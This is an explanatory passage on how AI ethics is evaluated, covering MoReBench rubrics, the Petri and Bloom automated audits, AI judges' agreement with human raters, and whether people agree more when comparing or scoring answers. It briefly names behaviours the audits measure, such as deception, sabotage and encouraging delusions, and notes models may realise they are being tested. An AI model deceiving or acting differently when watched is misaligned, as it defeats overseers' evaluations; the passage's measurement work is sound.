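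The working paper also tested a way to make awards steadier, which was to convert simulated juries' punishment ratings to dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted awards were closer to the sample's median award than the juries' own dollar figures were, and the error was typically less than half as large. Similarly, raters in an AI evaluation could judge only how serious a failing is, and someone else could decide the consequences of each level of seriousness.

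Similar questions can measure different things. When an injury was more severe, people wanted to punish the company more but were not more outraged at its behaviour. A rubric for the car advertisement therefore needs to specify whether raters should judge the deception or the crash that might follow.

### Expert criteria for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses much more detailed rubrics than the three-line one. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas a model advises a person, and in others it must act on its own, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each dilemma has its own rubric of at least 20 criteria, which one expert wrote and another reviewed. The criteria cover the quality of a model's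 reasoning, such as whether it identifies the relevant considerations and weighs them against each other, and don't require a particular conclusion.

Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something critically harmful to the answer, to +3, for something critically important. An AI judge decides whether the reasoning meets each one. By the researchers' description, the score amounts to

score = 100 × (weight of satisfied criteria) / (weight of all criteria),

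with minus signs ignored. A positive criterion is satisfied if the reasoning meets it, and a negative one if the reasoning avoids it. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of +3, +2 and −3. A model that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third scores 100 × 6/8, or 75.

Fewer than one in ten criteria are negative. Based on the published frequencies, an average rubric has a total weight of about 52, so one error weighted −3 lowers the score by about 6 points out of 100. A model could recommend something the experts consider critically harmful and still score 94. A blank response would score about 10 because it avoids every error. Someone who wants to know whether a model ever gives dangerous advice therefore needs to look at the individual criteria.

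The reported agreement is good for such subtle material. Two experts independently checked three models' answers to 100 dilemmas against the criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. GPT-oss-120b, the AI judge the researchers chose, had an F1 score of 76.3 out of 100 against an expert's decisions. GPT-5 did only slightly better, at 77.5, and cost about 80 times as much. These figures measure whether raters agree that a given criterion is met, but they don't show that two experts working separately would write the same criteria.

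Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions. The two groups' reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The main criticism concerns how the experts worded their criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas. The experts had been instructed to write criteria that describe what most good answers would include and don't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked every criterion against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The rewrites changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

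The rewrite changed the models' scores more than their ranking. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, and the top three and bottom three kept their places. But with a pass mark of 80, all 13 models would have failed under the original wording and passed under the new one.

It is less clear which wording is right. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original criteria were too specific and made models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. But more general criteria are also easier to satisfy, and a test on which every model scores above 84 leaves less room to distinguish good from excellent reasoning. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models whose scores rose. There is no human baseline to settle the question, because nobody has scored philosophers' own answers to the full set of dilemmas.

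### Scores in automated audits

MoReBench tests how a model reasons about a dilemma, while automated audits test what a model does. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings in a long conversation with the model under test. An AI judge then scores the conversation on criteria such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The latest major version, Petri 3.0, appeared in May 2026, when the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development.

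The judge gives each conversation a score from 1 to 10 on each criterion and cites the messages that justify it. These are absolute judgments, but Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends using them to compare runs. It says the differences are more informative than the scores themselves, because judges are fairly consistent within one rubric but not perfectly calibrated across criteria. If the rubric changes, users should score every model again. They should also check first whether the simulation broke down or the model realised it was being tested, since either can make the other scores meaningless.

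Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about average scores. It ran each model through 181 scenarios with each of two AI auditors, and three AI judges scored all 362 conversations. A model's average score for deception depends on how many scenarios give it a chance to deceive, and the developers call that number largely arbitrary. Adding a hundred harmless scenarios would improve the average even if the model stayed the same. The score for a single conversation does not have this problem. The release does not report how often the judges agreed with people.

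*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, now part of Petri, for measuring how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. An AI model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, and an AI judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The tool's headline figure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

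Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. The researchers note that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both. Forty conversations is also a small sample for 12 behaviours.

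A rank correlation cannot show whether a judge puts the threshold in the right place. Suppose people give four conversations 2, 5, 6 and 8, and an AI judge gives them 4, 7, 8 and 10. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but if a score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour, people find it in one conversation and the judge finds it in three. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two extremes. This is reassuring for blatant cases, but the results remain least certain for borderline ones, where a single point can change the outcome.

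Judges also scored the same conversations five times, which tests the scores' reliability but not their validity. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

### When several scores are reasonable

All these checks compare an AI judge with a human verdict that they treat as correct. The main objection is that many questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, a careful rater asked whether answer B, the "sold as seen" advertisement, deceives the buyer might think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible, depending on what counts as deception. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within one person's mind.

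Most studies make each rater pick a single answer and treat the majority's choice as correct. That loses information, as this invented example shows.

| Raters' views on whether B deceives | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 60% | 30% |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 40% | 10% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| **"Yes" when they must pick one** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Accept "yes" as reasonable** | **60%** | **90%** |

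The undecided raters in the second group split evenly when they have to choose, so the two groups give identical results. But a company that wants to block any advertisement most people could reasonably call deceptive has a much stronger case for blocking in the second group. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover raters' underlying views from single answers unless raters have instructions for what to do when several ratings seem right.

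This can lead developers to choose the wrong AI judge. A judge that resolves doubtful cases as people do will appear accurate, even if it disagrees with them about which answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. None of the tasks concerned the ethics of a model's conduct, though toxicity comes close. On toxicity, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When they allowed for several reasonable ratings, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's.

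The 30% is the largest gap the researchers report, and it depends on an assumption about which other ratings people would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only single human answers, so they simulated a range of possibilities based on how the AI judges behaved. When few raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, the best conventional measure worked almost as well as the new method. The gap became substantial once about 20% to 30% of those raters would have accepted both. Nobody has measured this share for moral criteria, but borderline cases like B suggest that it could be high.

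The researchers propose four remedies:

- Where possible, write instructions that resolve the doubt, for example by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.
- Otherwise, ask raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable, and compare how often people and the AI judge accept each one.
- If single answers already exist, collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to do almost as well as full data.
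- If only single answers are available, compare the whole spread of human answers with the judge's spread instead of using the majority label.

Marking every reasonable rating takes raters more effort and may cost more. The method also applies only to scales with separate options, so it would suit a score from 1 to 7 better than a continuous scale from 0 to 100.

In ethics, the first remedy also builds the rubric author's moral views into the scores. If a rubric counts every concealed danger as deception, raters will agree about B, but only because the author has decided that "sold as seen" is no excuse. An author with the opposite view could write the opposite rule and get equally good agreement.

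### When to use yes-or-no items

A common way to reduce doubt is to split a broad criterion into narrow yes-or-no items. This works best when a rater can point to the words that settle the question. "Does the advertisement mention the brakes?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the advertisement honest?", and the developer can see from a failed item what to correct.

Each rubric item needs to set only one condition. Zhu and Lazar matched criteria that experts wrote for MoReBench with criteria written by AI models that made the same or nearly the same moral point, which gave 5,181 pairs. When the AI judge applied both criteria in a pair to the same answers, it marked the experts' criteria as met 81.4% of the time and the models' 89.4% of the time. The experts had often added a second condition, such as requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane", so an answer could make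 the main point and still fail.

Adding items to a rubric does not always improve it. In a report on automated grading in general, RAND found that more complex grading pipelines reduced error less than a single-rubric method did.

Lists of items also reward coverage. A longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, so MoReBench has a second version of its score that is divided by response length. Even a small model can produce a good list of considerations. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics, Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics covered 86.2% of what the experts had included, close to the 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ordinary answers to the same dilemmas, Llama scored 53.5% against the experts' criteria and Claude scored 70.9%.

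Narrow items most often miss how the parts of an answer fit together. An advertisement that says "brakes may benefit from attention at the next service" mentions the brakes but still leaves the buyer thinking the car is safe to drive. An answer to a moral dilemma can likewise name every consideration and then recommend something that doesn't follow from them. Zhu and Lazar accept that the current rubric method cannot test for this. A rater has to judge the answer as a whole, so a rubric for advice or moral reasoning needs at least one broad criterion, even if raters agree less about it.

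## Do human raters agree more when they compare?

Supporters of pairwise judgment expect it to help most with broad questions. A rater may hesitate between a 4 and a 5 for an answer's honesty but see at once which of two answers is more honest. *Comparative Separation* (2026) makes the usual claim that people are more reliable and consistent when they compare than when they rate directly, and says that Thurstone's law of comparative judgment established this. The law is a model of how people compare things and how to turn their choices into a scale, so researchers have to test the claim by trying both formats on the same material. Several teams have done so, though none of their experiments was chiefly about ethics.

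### Both formats on the same material

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People scored single answers from 1 to 7, and separately picked the better of two answers or called them equal. In 500 comparisons, the verdict implied by the scores differed from the direct choice 58% of the time, not far below the 67% or so expected if verdicts were drawn at random from the three options. The contradictions tended to occur when raters saw the answers as close in quality. Raters also seemed to use different criteria in the two tasks, sometimes giving the denser answer a higher score but choosing the more accurate one in a comparison.

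These contradictions show that the formats measure somewhat different things, but not which one is more reliable. The study's agreement figures don't show this either, because they are in different units. One rater's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, and one rater's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. The second figure counts half a match when only the rater or only the majority said "equal". Random choices would score about 56% under that rule.

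Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a cleaner test. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible answers, from a dataset that Anthropic published for training helpful and harmless models. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science judged the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order, with two students on each item. They scored single answers from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other they chose A, B or neither and said how large the difference was. Half the items came from the "harmless" part of the dataset, but the students judged "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined.

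| Agreement between two students | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa on the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The last three rows use preferences that the researchers derived from the scores, so both columns concern the same question. Each format has slightly higher agreement on two of the four measures. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are easier to make or less ambiguous.

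The format did affect which items the students disagreed on most. The researchers called an item ambiguous when the two students' verdicts were three or four points apart. About 10% of the scored answers and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The same student favoured the same answer in both formats only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed when comparing, although the kappa was higher (0.50 against 0.40). Pooling the judgments from both formats did not raise overall agreement.

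Judging translations side by side did raise agreement between raters, but apparently not because they chose a winner. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations shown together, or only said which of two was better or that they were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three settings. The researchers turned every result into a win, a loss or a tie and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

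| Setting | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors in two translations together | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement rose most when translators saw both texts and still had to mark the errors, partly because translators who see the same mistake in two texts usually mark it in both. For the Chinese texts, consistency in marking shared errors rose from 27% to 68%. When translators only chose the better text, they agreed barely more than when they judged one at a time. AI judges showed a similar advantage in *MENLO*.

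Song and colleagues suspect that just choosing the better translation is harder because the translator has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. A rater who must say which of two answers is more ethical faces the same difficulty if one is more honest and the other less likely to cause harm.

A smaller study favoured comparison more consistently. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images. On every task, they agreed more when comparing than when scoring. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons but left out pairs to which a rater had given equal scores. This should have helped the scores by removing pairs that the rater could not separate, but agreement was still higher for comparisons.

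### Comparisons nearer to ethics

When people compare models on ethics, they often see no difference. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie in 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Each participant judged only their own conversation, so no two people judged the same pair of answers, and the tie rate cannot show whether they agreed. It shows how often individuals could pick a winner. Ties on the overall winner were more common among older people, at 12.5% for those aged 55 and over compared with 9.7% for those under 35. The study also paired models for which the winner seemed hardest to predict, which probably produced more ties than random pairing would have.

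Petrova and colleagues recommend replacing open conversation with scenarios that bring out ethical differences, such as sensitive topics and requests for high-stakes advice. But people can disagree about those too. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to follow a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. They compared three versions: a baseline, one trained on about 2,800 answers that experts had written or approved, and one trained on those answers and 5,400 preference pairs. The judges were three senior scholars who had led the teams of experts and helped define the framework, so they knew it unusually well.

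The scholars wrote 150 new questions for the test. For each question and each pairing of versions, every scholar saw two anonymous answers in random order and chose one of four outcomes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both fail. Under the instructions, a tie meant that the two answers were of comparably high quality, and "both fail" meant that both had serious errors or did not address the question.

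Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.142 overall. It was 0.183 and 0.151 in the two pairings that included the baseline, and 0.036 when the scholars compared the two trained versions. The published vote shares imply that two scholars gave the same verdict on about 30% of questions in this last pairing, compared with about 28% expected by chance.

Their verdicts on the baseline and the first trained version show one source of the disagreement.

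| Scholar | Trained version better | Baseline better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 7% | 25% | 32% |
| Second | 58% | 14% | 22% | 6% |
| Third | 61% | 22% | 12% | 5% |

The first scholar rejected both answers about five times as often as the others did, so some of the disagreement was about how good an answer must be rather than which was better. The scholars also weighed six criteria, including factual correctness, consistency with the framework and overall usefulness, so two of them could agree about an answer's ethics and still disagree about which answer was better.

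All three scholars still preferred the trained version by a wide margin. Disagreements about single questions partly cancel out over 150 questions, so raters with a low kappa can agree on which model is better, but their verdicts are much weaker evidence about any one answer.

Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, collected scores and comparisons from the same raters on the same answers. Their test measures whether a model adapts to a user's state, for example by giving a simpler answer to somebody who is tired. Ethics is at most a small part of this, and the researchers assessed safety separately. Four models answered under five conditions:

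- with no information about the user's state;
- with an invented state, given as percentages for readiness, focus and steadiness;
- with a wrong state in the same form;
- with the right state and instructions on how to adapt to it;
- with a wrong state and the instructions that would suit it.

Raters saw two anonymous answers and the user's correct state. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how well it suited that state, then named a winner or a tie. An incorrect answer earned no credit for winning. One rater judged each of 599 pairs, and a second rater independently judged 120 of them. Their agreement on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.959 for correctness and 0.884 for suitability, but only 0.551 for the winner.

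The researchers think near-ties may explain the gap. If one rater gives two answers a 4 and a 5, and another gives them a 5 and a 4, their scores differ by only one point on each answer, but they prefer different answers. The agreement on correctness is also less impressive than it looks, because the models' average correctness scores ranged from 4.7 to 5.0, and raters who give almost everything a 5 have little room to disagree.

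### Absolute judgments nearer to ethics

People can agree very closely on moral scores when the cases differ widely. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Moral Composition Arena, a test of how AI models judge people who have done more than one good or bad thing. To check the material, three annotators rated 229 acts on a five-level scale with written definitions, from −2 for extreme harm or grave crime to +2 for exceptional virtue. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.948, and two annotators chose the same level 88.8% of the time.

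The researchers also ran a pairwise study with 25 other participants. Each question described two acts by each of two people and asked which person was morally better, with no tie allowed. Five pairs were clear contrasts, such as two extreme virtues against two minor ones. The other five set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues, and were closely matched according to the AI models' ratings of the separate acts. For example, one person might have pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car, but also lied to a friend to avoid missing a television show. The other might have enforced a rule and given a homeless person a spare sandwich.

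In 91.2% of the clear contrasts and 62.4% of the close ones, participants chose the person whom ten AI models rated higher. Based on the published vote counts, two participants picked at random would agree on about 84% of the clear contrasts and 52% of the close ones, compared with 50% if they chose by coin toss.

Those participants judged people's conduct. In *UDHRBench* (2026), two annotators instead judged AI answers to questions about human rights, labelling them as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They agreed on 81.9% of the 270 answers that both labelled, with a weighted kappa of 0.801. They had also written the questions, so they probably shared an understanding of what a good answer would contain, and annotators who hadn't written them might agree less.

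### Scores that change from one occasion to the next

Other evidence suggests that moral scores can be quite unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in which one person had scored the same or very similar items more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

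Differences that large were unusual, but smaller ones were common. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests with the same meaning, and in 29% of cases a person scored the two requests more than 15 points apart. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so the errors did not cancel out. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

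This shows that harm labels can depend heavily on the rater, but not that the filtered labels are more accurate. A person who gives almost every request a 95 will look very consistent, even if some of the requests are harmless. This may partly explain the link between consistency and high harm ratings.

The study also doesn't show that comparisons would be steadier, because Ghafouri and colleagues tested repeated scores but not repeated comparisons. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but doubt that this holds for unfamiliar questions about values, where people may form a view only when asked. A rater with no settled view on an ethical question could be as inconsistent in choosing between two answers as in scoring one.

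### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table lists the main figures from the studies nearer to ethics that measured agreement between raters.

| Source | What raters did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sencar and colleagues | Compared two answers, with four outcomes | Fleiss' kappa 0.142 |
| Arroyo Gallego and colleagues | Named the better answer or a tie | Gwet's AC2 0.551 |
| Arroyo Gallego and colleagues | Scored suitability from 1 to 5 | Gwet's AC2 0.884 |
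| Zhang and colleagues | Chose between two closely matched people | About 52% raw |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rated acts on five levels | Krippendorff's alpha 0.948 |
| *UDHRBench* | Labelled answers on three levels | Weighted kappa 0.801 |

The studies in the table differ in much more than format, so they are weak evidence about whether people agree more when they compare or when they score. At first glance, people seem to agree more when they score, which is the opposite of the common claim.

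The largest difference is in the difficulty of the items. Zhang and colleagues' 25 participants used one format throughout, and their agreement fell from about 84% to 52% when the pairs became closer. The three annotators scored a huge range of acts. At one end, a judge takes bribes and sends innocent people to jail, and at the other, a rescuer suffers burns. Few people would confuse the two. Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that would result from matching their scores at random, so it rises when the items are more varied. If the annotators had scored only minor virtues, errors of the same size would have given a much lower alpha.

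Researchers sometimes choose difficult items on purpose. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), annotators compared how strongly texts expressed worry about immigration. They saw only pairs on which two scoring methods disagreed, and their agreement was modest. Song and colleagues also paired translation systems of similar quality. *UDHRBench*, by contrast, ensured a mixture of good and bad answers by requiring at least a third of those in its shared sample to be misaligned.

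Agreement also depends on what is being judged. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a four-way comparison much like the scholars', with two kinds of tie, on a task its researchers call objectively decidable. Its three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, five times the scholars' figure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies and found that human agreement averaged an alpha of 0.61 in the more reliable half and 0.28 in the less reliable half. That gap is much larger than any effect of format in the student and translation experiments, where the coefficients changed by at most 0.13.

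The coefficients also correct for chance agreement differently. Suppose two raters each pass or fail 100 answers. Both pass the same 90, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the answers, but Cohen's kappa is −0.05 because chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. Gwet's coefficient is 0.89 because it uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. Fleiss' kappa behaves like Cohen's in this example, so the 0.142 and the 0.551 in the table are not on the same scale.

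Ties cause a further problem, because the agreement rate depends on whether they are counted. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students saw no difference in 20% of their pairwise verdicts. Two students agreed 59% of the time with ties included. If the researchers had dropped every pair in which either student saw no difference, agreement would have risen to a little over 70%.

The effect can be greater in ethics, where ties are more common. If 65% of verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly between the two answers, two raters who guess at those rates will agree 48% of the time, mostly because both declare a tie. Dropping the ties removes this source of agreement but leaves at most 35% of the pairs, which are probably the easiest to judge.

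### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would have the same raters judge the same answers in both formats, with enough time in between to forget their first verdicts. Half the raters would score first and the other half would compare first. *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), a study of how people estimate the effort software tasks need, shows how hard this is to arrange. In one experiment the same people used both formats on different items, and in another different people used each format on the same items. The researchers acknowledge that neither experiment compares the two formats under the same conditions.

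Raters should also judge the same quality when they compare answers as when they score them. If they choose the more honest of two answers, they should score honesty, not overall quality. *PresenceBench* does not meet this condition, because its raters scored correctness and suitability but chose an overall winner.

A test needs three conditions to separate the effect of seeing two answers from the effect of choosing between them: raters score one answer at a time, score two answers shown together, or choose between two answers. Song and colleagues came closest to this design, but they had raters mark errors instead of giving scores. Their results suggest that seeing two answers helps more than choosing a winner, at least for translation.

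To compare the results, researchers would turn the scores into wins, losses and ties, keep the ties, and use the same agreement coefficient for both formats. They would decide in advance how large a difference in scores counts as a win, because on a scale from 0 to 100 equal scores are rare and a difference of one or two points may mean nothing. The items should include clear and close pairs in known proportions, as well as pairs in which both answers are bad. Repeating some items in the same format would show how often raters contradict themselves, which limits how far they can be expected to agree with each other.

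Comparison can also save time and money. Song and colleagues found that choosing the better translation took about 60% less time per translation than marking errors in one at a time. For the same money, a project could collect about two and a half times as many verdicts. If one rater's verdict has a reliability of 0.24, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of two and a half verdicts at roughly 0.44. This approximation suggests that comparison could give more reliable results for the same money even if single comparisons are no more reliable than single scores. However, the project would lose the record of what was wrong with each translation.

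For ethics, Sencar and colleagues' 150 questions would be a good place to start. Their experts had already labelled single answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable while collecting training material. If the three scholars used these labels for the test answers, researchers could see whether the scholars agree more about which answers are unacceptable than about which of two answers is better.

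## Does seeing two cases together change the moral verdict?

Disagreement between raters is partly noise, which averages out as a project collects more verdicts. Some effects of format remain however many raters take part. For example, people may judge an action worse than another when they see each alone, but better when they see the two side by side. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. In separate evaluation, each person judges one case without seeing the other, while in joint evaluation, each person sees both. Pairwise judgments always involve joint evaluation. Absolute judgments usually involve separate evaluation, although a rater can also score two answers shown together.

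In most of the moral research on this effect, people judged human conduct, such as killing one person to save others, rather than the answers of AI models.

### Why a second case can change a verdict

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposed that some features are hard to judge until another case is in view. In the best-known example, one music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. The number of entries is hard to judge alone because few people know whether 10,000 is a lot for a music dictionary, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

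The same effect can occur when people judge charities. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, described two invented charities to 94 people. The first spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The second spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many lives. People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $156 if it was the first and $254 if it was the second. People who saw both said they would give $310 to the first and $102 to the second. High overheads look bad on their own, but it is hard to judge whether five lives for $1,000 is impressive without seeing another charity.

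AI answers could have the same effect on raters. In the car example, the advertisement saying the brakes "may benefit from attention at the next service" might seem honest enough by itself, but it is plainly evasive next to one that says the brakes are faulty. Raters find it especially hard to notice missing information when no other answer supplies it.

Seeing a second case does not always reverse the verdict. *Choice Bracketing revisited* (2025) repeated another of Hsee's experiments, on evaluating two job candidates. One candidate was ahead by about half a standard deviation when people evaluated them separately, and the two were level when people evaluated them together. The reversal in the original experiment had not been statistically significant either.

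### Killing one person to save several

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect with two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway train. In the "divert" case, flipping a switch sends a boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the "drop" case, flipping a switch opens a trapdoor under a large man. He falls in front of the boxcar and dies, but his body slows it enough for five workers to escape.

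The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see the first case, the second case or both. Those who saw both had time to flip only one switch. The last column of the table gives the principle that supports each choice when people see both cases.

| Choice | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation | Supporting principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one man to save five | 41% | 45% | Save as many lives as possible |
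| Divert the boxcar to save three | 75.5% | 18.1% | Never use a person's death as a means |
| Do nothing | 59% (drop case), 24.5% (divert case) | 37.2% | Never actively cause harm |

Diverting was much more popular than dropping in separate evaluation but much less popular in joint evaluation, where its share fell from 75.5% to 18.1%. That fall exaggerates how far people's moral views changed, because the two formats offered different options. In separate evaluation people chose between acting and doing nothing, while in joint evaluation they could divert, drop or do nothing. Somebody who thinks both actions are permissible can consistently divert when the alternative is doing nothing and drop when both actions are available, because dropping saves more people.

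A rough calculation separates the two effects. It assumes that everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar. If nobody's views depended on the format, 41% would choose to drop the man in joint evaluation, 34.5% to divert the boxcar and 24.5% to do nothing. The actual share for diverting was about 16 points lower, and roughly three quarters of the difference went to doing nothing. Seeing both cases therefore made some people less willing to act at all.

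In a second experiment, the researchers asked people in joint evaluation to choose again as if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. Counting these second choices, about 65% of the whole group preferred dropping the man and about a third preferred diverting the boxcar. A forced choice between the two actions would therefore have clearly favoured dropping the man, although about a third of the group had initially rejected both.

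The third experiment is the cleanest test of a reversal because participants judged the same quality, morality, in both formats. People who saw one case rated how moral it would be to flip the switch, from 1 to 10. Diverting averaged 6.0 and dropping averaged 5.0. People who saw both cases rated which action was more moral, from −5 (dropping is much better) to 5 (diverting is much better). Their average was −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.02), so the order reversed, but the preference for dropping was slight.

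In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a wider set of dilemmas, across six studies with 719 participants in total. In separate evaluation, people rated killing one person directly to save many as morally worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. The order reversed in joint evaluation, including when the same people judged the dilemmas in both formats.

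A conference poster on this research, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, reports average ratings from an experiment with 305 people and six pairs of dilemmas. The direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved five. In separate evaluation, the direct killing averaged 0.13 and the indirect killing 1.32, on a scale where higher numbers mean more morally right. In joint evaluation, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. The statistical test shows that the gap between the two actions changed with the format. But the joint averages differ by only 0.09, which is close to a tie, so the test doesn't show that people in joint evaluation preferred the direct killing.

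### Seeing two options or choosing between them

Research on medical ethics helps separate the effect of seeing two options together from the effect of choosing between them. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people how ethical it was to fund treatments for a fictional cancer. In each pair, one treatment saved more patients but left them with a symptom such as chest pain or mouth sores, and the other relieved the symptom but saved fewer patients.

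In one experiment, all participants gave ratings, and only the presentation differed. Those who saw two treatments side by side rated the more effective one about 1.1 points higher than the other on average, while those who saw one treatment at a time rated the two about equally. The effect might have been larger if the evaluations had been truly separate, because people who rate eighteen treatments in a row can remember earlier ones. The same is true of raters who score a long series of AI answers. About half of the 249 participants failed a comprehension check, but including them did not materially change the results.

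Other experiments showed both options together and varied the task. Some people chose the more ethical option, and others rated both. In a third task, called matching, one number was missing, and people filled in the value that would make the two options equally ethical. If a treatment saves 85% of patients and someone answers that 80% would be enough to match its rival, that person evidently prefers the treatment at its actual rate. The table shows how often people favoured the option that saved more lives. The last row comes from the experiment with students in Landy and colleagues' poster.

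| Options and participants | Choosing | Rating both | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments, recruited online | 57% | 62% | 85% |
| Treatments, students | 46% | 42% | 59% |
| Direct and indirect killing, students | 54% | 52% | 86% |

In all three rows, choosing and rating gave similar results. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the pattern fits Song and colleagues' finding that seeing two translations together affected raters more than picking a winner did. Asking raters to score two answers shown together would probably reveal much the same moral preferences as asking them to choose one, and would also show how good or bad each answer is.

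Matching much more strongly favoured the option that saved more lives. It makes people work out a trade-off between lives and something else, which draws their attention to the numbers. Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required*, found that matching also reversed people's views on which of two killings was more clearly forbidden, permissible or required.

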